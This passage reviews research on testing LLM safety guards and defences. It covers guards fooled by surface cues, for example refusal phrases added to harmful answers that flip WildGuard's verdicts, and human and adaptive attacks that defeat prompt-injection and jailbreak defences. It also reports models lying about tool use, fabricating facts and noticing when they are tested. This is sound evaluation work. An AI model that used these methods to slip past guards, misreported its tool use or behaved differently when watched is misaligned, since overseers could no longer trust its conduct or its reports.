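Guard models and probes can respond to surface features, such as blunt wording, instead of harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on new data, and attributes the drop to reliance on superficial patterns. Reliance on wording is obvious in filters that match phrases. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) describes a good score for such a filter on a fixed list of prompts as "wording-coverage, not behaviour-coverage".

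Shortcuts also make filters block harmless text. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested defences against hidden instructions (prompt injections) by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second ones. After training with a defence called StruQ, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. In the training data, attacks often come late in the prompt, so the model had apparently learned to treat whatever came second as an attack.

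Li and colleagues also tested guards on harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. The guard LakeraGuard flagged 58.5% of these, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. However, the two groups contain different prompts, so the words may not explain the whole difference. Removing the words and retesting the same prompts is a fairer test. This lowered LakeraGuard's rate by only 11 points, but it lowered the rate of another guard, ProtectAIv2, by 30 points, from 53.9% to 23.8%. The words therefore explain most of ProtectAIv2's extra false alarms but only a small part of LakeraGuard's.

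A filter that relies on shortcuts can both miss attacks and block harmless content. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that trained defences for AI agents missed 73% to 86% of attacks that lacked the usual surface features and blocked 25% to 71% of harmless content.

Guards that check the model's answers have a related problem with refusal phrases. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that WildGuardMix, the data used to train WildGuard, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless, so a guard can learn to treat apologetic language as a sign of safety. They then added refusal phrases to harmful answers without changing the rest of the text. At least one of three phrases changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of the answers, compared with 0.7% for three control sentences without a refusal. WildGuard had originally recognised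 only 67% of the answers as harmful, so it lost more than half of its correct detections.

Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers changed their verdicts in only about 5% of cases, close to their rates for the control sentences. This comparison supports the training-data explanation, though the guards differ in other ways. Feng and colleagues also reduced the failures without retraining the guards. They switched off the internal components most responsible for the shortcut, which cut the average failure rate of seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% with little effect on their ordinary accuracy.

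### Retraining a guard on every wording

If a guard treats bluntness as harm because of its training data, better data should help. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of his requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. After each training run, he reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. He also measured recall on 24 outside sets of harmful prompts, and false alarms on XSTest's harmless questions, which contain alarming words.

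| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | False alarms, harmless indirect requests | False alarms, XSTest | Recall on outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
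| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | About 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Karne's paper reports two results for retraining, 98% and 89%, from different runs. The guard reached 98% when only the harmful requests appeared at all three levels. The harmless examples were ordinary conversations, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm and flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests. It reached 89% when the harmless requests also appeared at all three levels, which removed nearly all of those false alarms. The 89% is the better figure to quote, because the first run's false alarms would make the guard hard to use.

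Developers often add hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to reduce false alarms. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal. These prompts tend to raise sensitive subjects indirectly, and all are labelled "safe", so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe even when the request was harmful. When he added them to the training run that used harmful requests in their original wording, recall on answered indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%.

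The damage was harder to see in the run with both kinds of request at all three levels. Recall on Karne's own test requests stayed at 91%, but recall on the outside sets fell from 55% to 44%, the same as without any retraining. Recall on outside prompts that used persuasion fell from 36% to 4%. A developer who tested only on their own rewrites would have concluded that the hard negatives did no harm.

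In the main result, retraining on both kinds of request raised recall by 65 points on Karne's test requests, which came from the same rewriter as the training data, but by only 11 points on the outside sets. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the first covers only harmful prompts that Gemma would answer, while the second covers all harmful prompts. The outside sets are also less varied than their number suggests, since 21 of the 24 are rewordings from SORRY-Bench. Still, the difference suggests that much of the 65-point gain depends on the style of the rewrites.

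Karne did not retrain any probes. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) proposes a different remedy for probes, in which the model is instructed to classify the input before the probe reads its internal states. The instruction made harmful and harmless inputs easier to separate across datasets, even when it used meaningless labels, but the paper does not claim that it closes the gap between familiar and new data.

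### False alarms on harmless text

Even with a 1% false positive rate, a guard raises about ten false alarms for every harmful request it receives if one request in a thousand is harmful. The rate also applies only to the kind of harmless text that the tester used to set the threshold. Karne's thresholds, set on WildChat, flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. When he reset them to flag 1% of that collection, WildGuard let through 258 of the 344 requests instead of 177. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states which harmless text was used to set the threshold.

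Sensitive but harmless requests usually produce more false alarms than everyday ones. *PGuard* (2026) reports that several versions of its guard blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries from real traffic, but about 6% to 15% of those in XSTest and OR-Bench. An operator whose users often ask about medicine, crime or security should expect rates closer to the higher range.

Retraining made this problem worse for Qwen3Guard. Its false alarms on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 13.7% even when Karne used the harmful requests in their original wording, so the rewrites were not the cause. Only the harmful examples contained alarming words. Adding harmless requests with such words at all three levels, along with a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text, reduced the rate to 4.8%, but recall on persuasive prompts was 13 points lower than without these additions. Retraining Llama Guard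 3 on both kinds of request raised its recall on answered indirect requests from 5% to about 90%, but its false alarms on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 29.6%, or to 13.3% with the additions.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports the same trade-off across six rounds of added training data and one change to the training objective. When the guard got better at catching disguised harmful requests, it tended to block more disguised harmless ones, and vice versa.

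One group of probes tested by Mishra and colleagues seemed to avoid this problem. With the threshold set on harmless requests containing alarming words, the probes caught far more harmful prompts than the model refused. But at that threshold, one of them also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the model refused 4% of them.

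## Testing with people who did not build the method

A team that tests a method on its own prompts can miss weaknesses that other people's prompts would expose. Karne's retrained guard, for example, improved far more on requests from its own rewriter than on outside sets. Outsiders can write prompts in advance and keep them from the builders, which gives an estimate of how often the system fails on prompts of that kind. They can also attack the finished system and adapt their approach to its answers, which shows how well it resists people trying to beat it.

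### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 he created for the study. The two largest groups of new prompts present a request as academic research (47 prompts) or corporate security work (28). Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop in accuracy, 6.5 percentage points.

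These figures measure accuracy across harmful and harmless prompts together, and the two sets differ greatly in their mix. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that catches 22% of harmful prompts and passes 97% of harmless ones would score 51% on the public set and 27% on the new one, even though those two rates stay the same. Comparing only the harmful prompts is fairer. The last two columns below are calculated from Young's totals, and the ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

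| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real, but Llama Guard 3's nearly disappears. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets.

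Young suggests choosing guards by how well they generalise rather than by overall accuracy, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as a possible choice. But a small gap between the two sets doesn't make a guard useful if it does badly on both. Granite-Guardian handled only about half of the harmful prompts correctly in either set, and it got a third of the harmless prompts wrong. In 11% of cases it answered the user instead of giving a verdict.

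### What the gap mixes together

Young attributes the drop partly to wording, since the aim is explicit in the public prompts and hidden in a plausible context in the new ones. That describes the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench well, but the other 700 harmful public prompts are published jailbreaks. The headline gap is therefore mostly between old jailbreaks and new requests in professional settings. Across all the guards, the error rate was 9% to 28% on JailbreakBench's categories, about 55% on the published jailbreaks and 97% on the requests presented as corporate security work. Indirect wording could explain the difference between the first and last figures, but the prompts also ask for different things.

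Some of the new prompts aren't clearly harmful. One asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, another pleads for a late refund after a death in the family, and a third asks which household chemicals people should never mix. The third is one of ten "boundary cases". Young evidently labelled most of these harmful, since the guards' "safe" verdicts on them count as misses. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard trained to detect violence and fraud wouldn't be expected to flag a request that only breaks a shop's returns policy.

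A guard can also miss a blunt request because its training did not cover the subject. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026) reports that two of three Llama Guard models allowed a prompt that openly asked how to cheat in a maths test. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that technical vocabulary also causes problems for guards, and provides a test set for finance, health and law. Experts labelled the prompts in that set, which helps in deciding what counts as harmful, but labelling prompts is a different task from writing them.

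The public prompts may also have been in the guards' training data, as Young suspects, though he acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove it. His own prompts were new to the guards' builders, but he both wrote them and ran the tests. He expected the new framings to defeat the guards, which may have influenced what he wrote.

The sample is small as well. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points either way for the 145 new prompts, and most of his categories contain only ten. That margin leaves out differences between writers. With J writers and N prompts in total, divided equally among them, a rough margin that includes them is

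margin of error ≈ 2 × √(σ_w² ÷ J + σ_p² ÷ N)

where σ_w is the standard deviation of the writers' true average scores and σ_p is the standard deviation among one writer's prompts. Suppose that σ_w is 10 points and σ_p is 45. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 20 points if one person writes them all and about 5 points if 25 people share the work. These values are invented, but whatever the real ones are, more prompts from the same writer can't reduce the first term. A tester with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more writers.

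A better design would give several outside writers the list of requests in the public set and let them choose the wording. Differences in topic could not then explain a gap between results on the two sets. If some of the writers also produced new blunt versions, the tester could separate the effect of a prompt being already published from the effect of it being blunt.

### Commissioning prompts from outsiders

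The consortium MLCommons bought the prompts for its industry benchmark AILuminate from outside suppliers. According to *AILuminate* (2025), it considered more than 25 possible suppliers, invited six to submit full proposals, and chose three after two rounds of interviews. Each supplied about a third of the prompts, spread evenly over 12 types of hazard. The suppliers had to state whether they had used a language model to help with each prompt, and to hand over any templates they used. Fifteen volunteers then checked samples for realism.

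MLCommons divided 24,000 prompts at random into an official set, which it keeps confidential, and a practice set for developers. It publishes only a tenth of the practice set. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check whether developers have tuned their models to the test. Like HarmBench's split, these precautions guard better against a model that has memorised prompts than against one that has learned the writers' style.

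The instructions to the suppliers also limit what the set can show about wording. Half the prompts represent "naive" users, who ask directly for hazardous answers, and the other half represent users who know a little about AI safety and add a misleading context. No supplier was asked for the worried, vague or rambling messages that people may send when they aren't thinking about safeguards. Outside writers will also produce blunt prompts if they are told to. Suppliers could also use language models to vary their own prompts, so the set is independent of the model builders but only partly human-written.

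People who know a subject from their work can supply situations that AI researchers would not think of, but researchers seldom ask them. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming. *Amplify Initiative* (2025) describes a project that did, in which Google and Makerere University in Uganda, with researchers in four other African countries, collected 8,091 queries in seven languages from 155 professionals, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders.

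The project trained its writers in workshops and through an app, which warned them when a new query was too similar to an existing one. Writers labelled each query by topic and by the social group it concerned, and local team members then checked it. The writers received payment or recognition such as certificates. Experienced professionals were hard to recruit because they were busy, so the team turned to younger ones, and the quality of the queries fell slightly.

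The resulting queries average 58 words and often describe a family or a community. In one, the writer persuaded a reluctant father to have a prostate screening, and the father now blames it for his urinary problems. The message states no harmful aim. The danger is that a model will confirm a false belief, and a prompt set built from lists of forbidden conduct could easily omit this danger. However, the instructions were to write queries likely to draw an unsafe answer, so the wording is not natural. The team has also published the queries, so they are no longer held out.

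### Keeping the writers' words

Later processing can remove the wording that made outside writers worth recruiting. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) used some of the English Amplify queries to build a test of guard models in ten African languages. GPT-5 turned each query into a set of rules, two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules, and Google Translate produced the African-language versions. The guards therefore read text produced by language models and a translation program, on subjects the professionals had contributed.

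The results are still useful evidence about language. Abdullahi and colleagues report F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a guard catches most violations and raises few false alarms. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 63.7 in English and 41.8 when both the rules and the conversations were in an African language. PolyGuard, a guard built for many languages, scored slightly higher in the African languages (60.9) than in English (58.3). Poor translations could explain part of the drop in other guards' scores, although the team discarded translations that did badly on an automatic check.

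Prompts that are only translated may also miss local harms. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that prompts adapted to a particular culture exposed failures that plain translations missed, though a language model did the adapting.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) combined 228 new prompts about Nigerian situations with 172 adapted from existing benchmarks, and translated all 400 into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They used blunt wording to see whether models recognise an undisguised harmful request in these languages. Two native speakers of each language judged whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt.

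The second judgement changes how we should read a low attack success rate. If only prompts that the model understands can get harmful answers, then

attack success rate = (share of prompts understood) × (share of those that get a harmful answer)

The model Aya 101 gave harmful answers to 60% of the English prompts but understood only 28% of the Yoruba ones, so its attack success rate in Yoruba could be at most 28%, even if it gave a harmful answer to every prompt it understood. Anyanwu and colleagues nevertheless found that attack success rose for most models in the Nigerian languages, by 23 points for GPT-4o Mini in Yoruba. Anyone who commissions prompts in a language that models handle poorly, or in heavy slang or professional jargon, should record whether the model understood each prompt separately from whether its answer was harmful.

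### What to tell the writers, and what to keep secret

A commissioner who wants prompts close to natural wording should give writers a person and a situation instead of a policy category. For example, the commissioner could describe a man who suspects his girlfriend and wants to see her chats, and ask writers what he would type. Writers should not see existing benchmark prompts, because they may copy the style, and they should not see the model's answers, because they would start choosing wording that works.

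Someone other than the writer should then check that each message still expresses the intended request. The same writers should supply the harmless messages used to measure false alarms, so that a guard can't tell the two kinds apart by style.

The builders should not see the prompts, the writers' instructions or any examples until they have frozen the system, because builders who know the instructions can generate similar text for training. Running the test on a company's servers also gives the company a copy of the prompts, so the tester needs either an agreement that the company won't train on them or a reserve of unused prompts to replace them.

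Such a test estimates how often the system fails on requests that these writers produce under these instructions. Its score is better evidence about unfamiliar wording than a score on the builders' own prompts. To estimate how often the system fails in use, a tester would also need to know how users word their requests.

### Human attackers against four defences in 2024

Prompts written in advance stay the same whatever the system does, but real attackers can rephrase a request after a refusal or spread it over several messages. In 2024, most researchers who published defences tested them with automated single-message attacks. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, asked experienced human testers to attack four of these defences, all built on a small Llama 3 model.

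The testers worked through 240 HarmBench requests. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and could send as many messages as they liked. If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. The table compares their results with a combined score for six automated attacks, in which a request counts as answered if any of the six worked.

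| Defence | Human attackers | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% in the defence's original paper |

The last row is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. CYGNET was a closed product, so Li and colleagues copied the automated result from its developers' paper, where the model may have had different standing instructions. They warn against comparing the two figures directly. The other three rows are better evidence because the same team ran both kinds of attack. Their gaps range from about 20 to 65 points. The human results also had to pass a stricter check, which required approval from the tester, a reviewer and finally GPT-4o.

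Even these rows don't show that people are inherently better attackers. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one message, while the automated attacks could send only one. The people could also vary the model's randomness setting, and up to three of them might try the same request. But two of the automated attacks could use the model's internal workings, which the people could not see. To isolate the effect of human skill, a study would have to restrict people to one message or let the programs hold a conversation. Li and colleagues suggest both for future work.

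Testers' skill also matters, and it depends on the subject. Most of the testers had tested at least three leading language models before release, but they lacked professional experience in biosecurity. They tried to recover hazardous biological knowledge from a model that had undergone unlearning, which was so difficult that the team dropped the 30-minute limit. They still beat the six automated attacks combined by about 26 points, but their success rate was lower than on any of the four HarmBench defences. A developer worried about experts should recruit experts, because a good result against generalists could reflect the testers' lack of expertise.

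### Twelve published defences and 500 competitors

A year later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). They argue that a defence should be tested against attackers who know about it and adapt to it. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

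Only two of the 12 defences were tested against harmful requests from users. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, the method behind the RR defence in the 2024 study. The other ten protect against prompt injection, a different problem, but the results show how much testing with a fixed list of attacks can mislead.

The next table gives results for seven of those ten, on two models. The static attack is one fixed text template. The adaptive attack is a program that generates new texts, checks the system's response and tries again, up to 800 times.

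| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

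GPT-5 Mini blocked every static attack even without a defence, so the static attacks could not show whether any defence helped. The adaptive attack still succeeded in 75% of cases against the model without a defence.

A comparison with the undefended results in the first row also shows that a few of the defences make the attack harder, though none comes close to stopping a determined attacker. Spotlighting did almost nothing for Gemini, but it lowered the adaptive success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. PIGuard lowered the rate on both models, but on Gemini it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

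Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the program attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

The humans' 100% success rate counts a task as beaten if any of hundreds of people working separately beat it, whereas the program had one run. If each of 30 people had an independent 10% chance of beating a task, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of them succeeded. Nasr and colleagues expect the program would also do much better with several independent runs.

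The success rate per submission is the least useful of the competition's measures. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it, though the filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants earned more points for shorter successful texts, so they had a reason to keep submitting variations once they had found one that worked, which would raise the rate. The mix of skilled and unskilled participants could also have differed between the two challenges.

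### A platform where automated attacks did better

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, reached an apparently opposite result. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a public platform where people try to get language models to reveal secrets or break other rules. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge eventually solved it in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

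An obvious explanation is the number of attempts, which averaged 472.5 in automated sessions and 8.0 in manual ones. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, 472 attempts would almost never all fail, while eight usually would. Users could come back for several sessions, so this calculation doesn't reproduce the platform's results, but it shows how large an advantage more attempts can give, even without better ideas.

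Mulla and colleagues had no record of which sessions had used a program, so they inferred it from behaviour, and the number of requests was the strongest clue. Their first set of rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests automated and those with ten or fewer manual. Somebody who gave up after three requests therefore counts as a manual failure, even if they had planned to write a program.

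Users also chose their own methods. People who can write an attack program may be better attackers in general, which would make automation look more effective than it is. They may also turn to automation only when a challenge is hard, which would make it look less effective. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes, but easy challenges probably explain much of that difference, because people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in a minute.

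In more than half of the "automated" cases, the same user worked both by hand and with a program. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones. In both groups, a person chose the target and decided how to attack it. The automated attacks in the 2024 study, by contrast, were standard methods that nobody had adapted to the defence, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together with the 2025 competition, they suggest that persistence and the ability to adapt matter more than whether an attack is manual or automated.

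### Setting up a live test

A developer who commissions a live test should recruit attackers with different backgrounds, including experts in the harms that matter most. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling the attackers how the defence works, since a real attacker may find out. The competitors in their study did not know which defences they faced, so even the 100% result came without that help. Judges should not know which system produced the answers, and the builders should not change the system during the test.

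The developer should also run the same test without the defence, and set limits on people, time, messages and attempts in advance. A single percentage hides these choices, so it is better to report

A(b) = share of requests that at least one attacker has got answered within budget b

for several values of b, where b might be minutes of work or messages sent. Two systems that both reach 70% in the end offer different protection if one holds out for a minute and the other for a day. In the 2024 study, successful attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence, which is little effort for someone who wants one particular answer.

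Attackers in a live test keep only the wording that works, so their success rate can be much higher than the rate for everyday requests. The 70.4% for CYGNET is the share of requests for which trained people eventually found wording that worked. An ordinary user who asks once may nearly always get a refusal.

We can learn more from a low rate. If skilled attackers could use any wording, tried ordinary indirect questions and still failed, those questions probably don't work for other people either. This holds only for the requests they attempted. Specialists may also skip the ordinary questions and go straight to elaborate methods, so the testers' logs should include what they asked first.

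## Comparing test prompts with what users type

A company whose model is already in use can test a new model by replaying users' past conversations, instead of guessing how people word their requests. OpenAI has published the fullest trial of this method, and outsiders can run a weaker version on public conversations.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model will give bad replies by having it write the next reply in a random sample of past conversations and measuring the share that are bad. They call this method deployment simulation. They also search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. After release, they grade real conversations with the model in the same way and compare the two rates. Few safety tests include this last step, which shows whether the forecast was right.

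The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from help with violent crime to false claims about having used a tool. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates, but it did so after the model's release and after improving the method.

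### Forecasts and real rates

The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used OpenAI's difficult prompts, which are real messages that earlier models handled badly. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of larger changes in disallowed content 92% of the time, and the difficult prompts 54%, but these rates come from only 13 cases. The simulation got 12 right and the difficult prompts seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed any of the difficult prompts on that topic, so they predicted no change each time. A set of prompts that every model passes is a poor way to predict changes, but without these three cases the simulation leads by only two, with nine right out of ten against seven. When small changes are also counted, the simulation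 was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

Results on the difficult prompts could also move in the opposite direction from the real rate. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to the difficult prompts on violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulation correctly forecast a fall.

This comparison suggests that selecting real user messages for difficulty makes them much less useful for forecasting. Both sets of prompts consist of messages that users sent, so the comparison isn't evidence that natural wording forecasts better than author-written wording.

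The simulation did less well against the assumption of no change. The team had preregistered a prediction that the simulation would do better, but the results did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error on the preregistered measure was slightly higher. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
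|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues suggest that the method has a fairly constant error, which matters most when the real rate stays about the same. A developer can't use the simulation only for the rates that will change, because nobody knows in advance which those are. But the assumption of no change can never predict a rise such as the threefold one in lying about tools, and it requires the previous model's real rates, which no benchmark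 provides.

The simulation's rates were also closer than estimates from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the team corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results, so it does not treat this as confirmation.

The largest forecasting error was a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. A forecast that assumed no change in the rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

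To find the cause of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations. The users' messages were then from the right period and had been sent to the right model, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated surroundings, such as the software that runs the model and its tools. Most of the largest errors remained. If the surroundings had been simulated perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Messages sent to the previous model were thus a fairly good substitute for those sent to the new one, at least over the few months between these releases.

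Recreating the surroundings is hardest when the model works as an agent, because its results depend on files and services that change. OpenAI tried the method on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, with another model simulating the tools' outputs. A judge model then tried to tell the real continuation of a session from the simulated one. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

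### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.38% of the transcripts from real traffic as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of those from standard tests, depending on the group of tests. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or doing school assignments. It labelled simulated conversations as evaluations at similar rates to real ones.

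The tests in this comparison covered coding, mathematics, cheating on tasks and scheming against developers, but none was a set of harmful requests. The model often relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. A one-line request for help with fraud has a different format, so the figures of 98.9% to 100% don't apply to AdvBench or HarmBench.

GPT-5.2 also sometimes mentioned in its reasoning, without being asked, that it was being evaluated. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The test rates are much lower than the detection rates when asked, but still much higher than the rate in real use.

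The AI company Reflection provides closer evidence on harmful requests in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It tested its Beam model on conversations written entirely by people. Some requests were harmless, some were harmful but framed innocently, and some were openly harmful. Beam mentioned being tested about as often on these as on real user messages from WildChat, except in the jailbreak tests, where it sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. So human-written safety prompts don't always make a model more likely to mention being tested than real messages do. However, Reflection cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

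Making a test realistic is harder when the task is suspicious. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built artificial coding sessions that imitated how the institute's staff use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. When the sessions involved ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance at telling them from real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. When sessions built the same way included opportunities to sabotage safety research, every model rated them more test-like than real use.

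A request for a bomb recipe could likewise show a model that it is being tested, however natural the wording. This would matter less if the model treated real users' requests for bomb recipes as equally likely to be tests, because it would then behave the same way in testing and in real use.

Recognising a test biases a model's score only if it changes the model's behaviour. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models 200 HarmBench requests, with and without added statements about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, but only 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the answer. A model that behaves this way whenever it notices a test would look about five percentage points safer than it is.

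But compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt stated that the situation was real. The models may simply become more careful when a prompt draws attention to the consequences. The effects also varied by model. Only 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant change, and some of those were increases. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. Nayan and colleagues therefore show that statements about the situation can raise or lower a safety score, but not that models recognise HarmBench requests as tests when the prompt doesn't mention testing.

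### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. It contains about a million conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who agreed to publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has checked how well these old conversations predict the behaviour of its newer models, first in a paper by Williams and colleagues and then in a blog post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). Both used about 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, but their figures differ because the blog post covers more models.

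| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus GPT-5 and o3 |
| Error compared with OpenAI's own recent data | Wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 | 1.86 times as large |
| Comparing models | Picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation of 0.57 within a category |
| Average error on misalignment categories, with the model's reasoning and without it | 2.5-fold and 3.1-fold | 3.6-fold and 4.0-fold |

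WildChat can show which failures are common and which are rare, because an average error of two- or threefold is small when failure rates range over four orders of magnitude. It is much less reliable for deciding which of two similar models is safer. Forecasts from it were right in under two thirds of cases, and guessing would be right in half. Individual forecasts can also be far off. In the blog post, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

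The last row of the table matters to outsiders because companies usually keep a model's full reasoning private. Judges who couldn't read the reasoning did only somewhat worse on average. Their accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

WildChat did worst on six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other categories. That multiple must use a different measure from the averages in the table, since these six are most of the eight misalignment categories, which had an average error of 3.6-fold. The weakness is to be expected, because people in 2023 did not use chatbots for the long tasks they now give to agents. About two thirds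 of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

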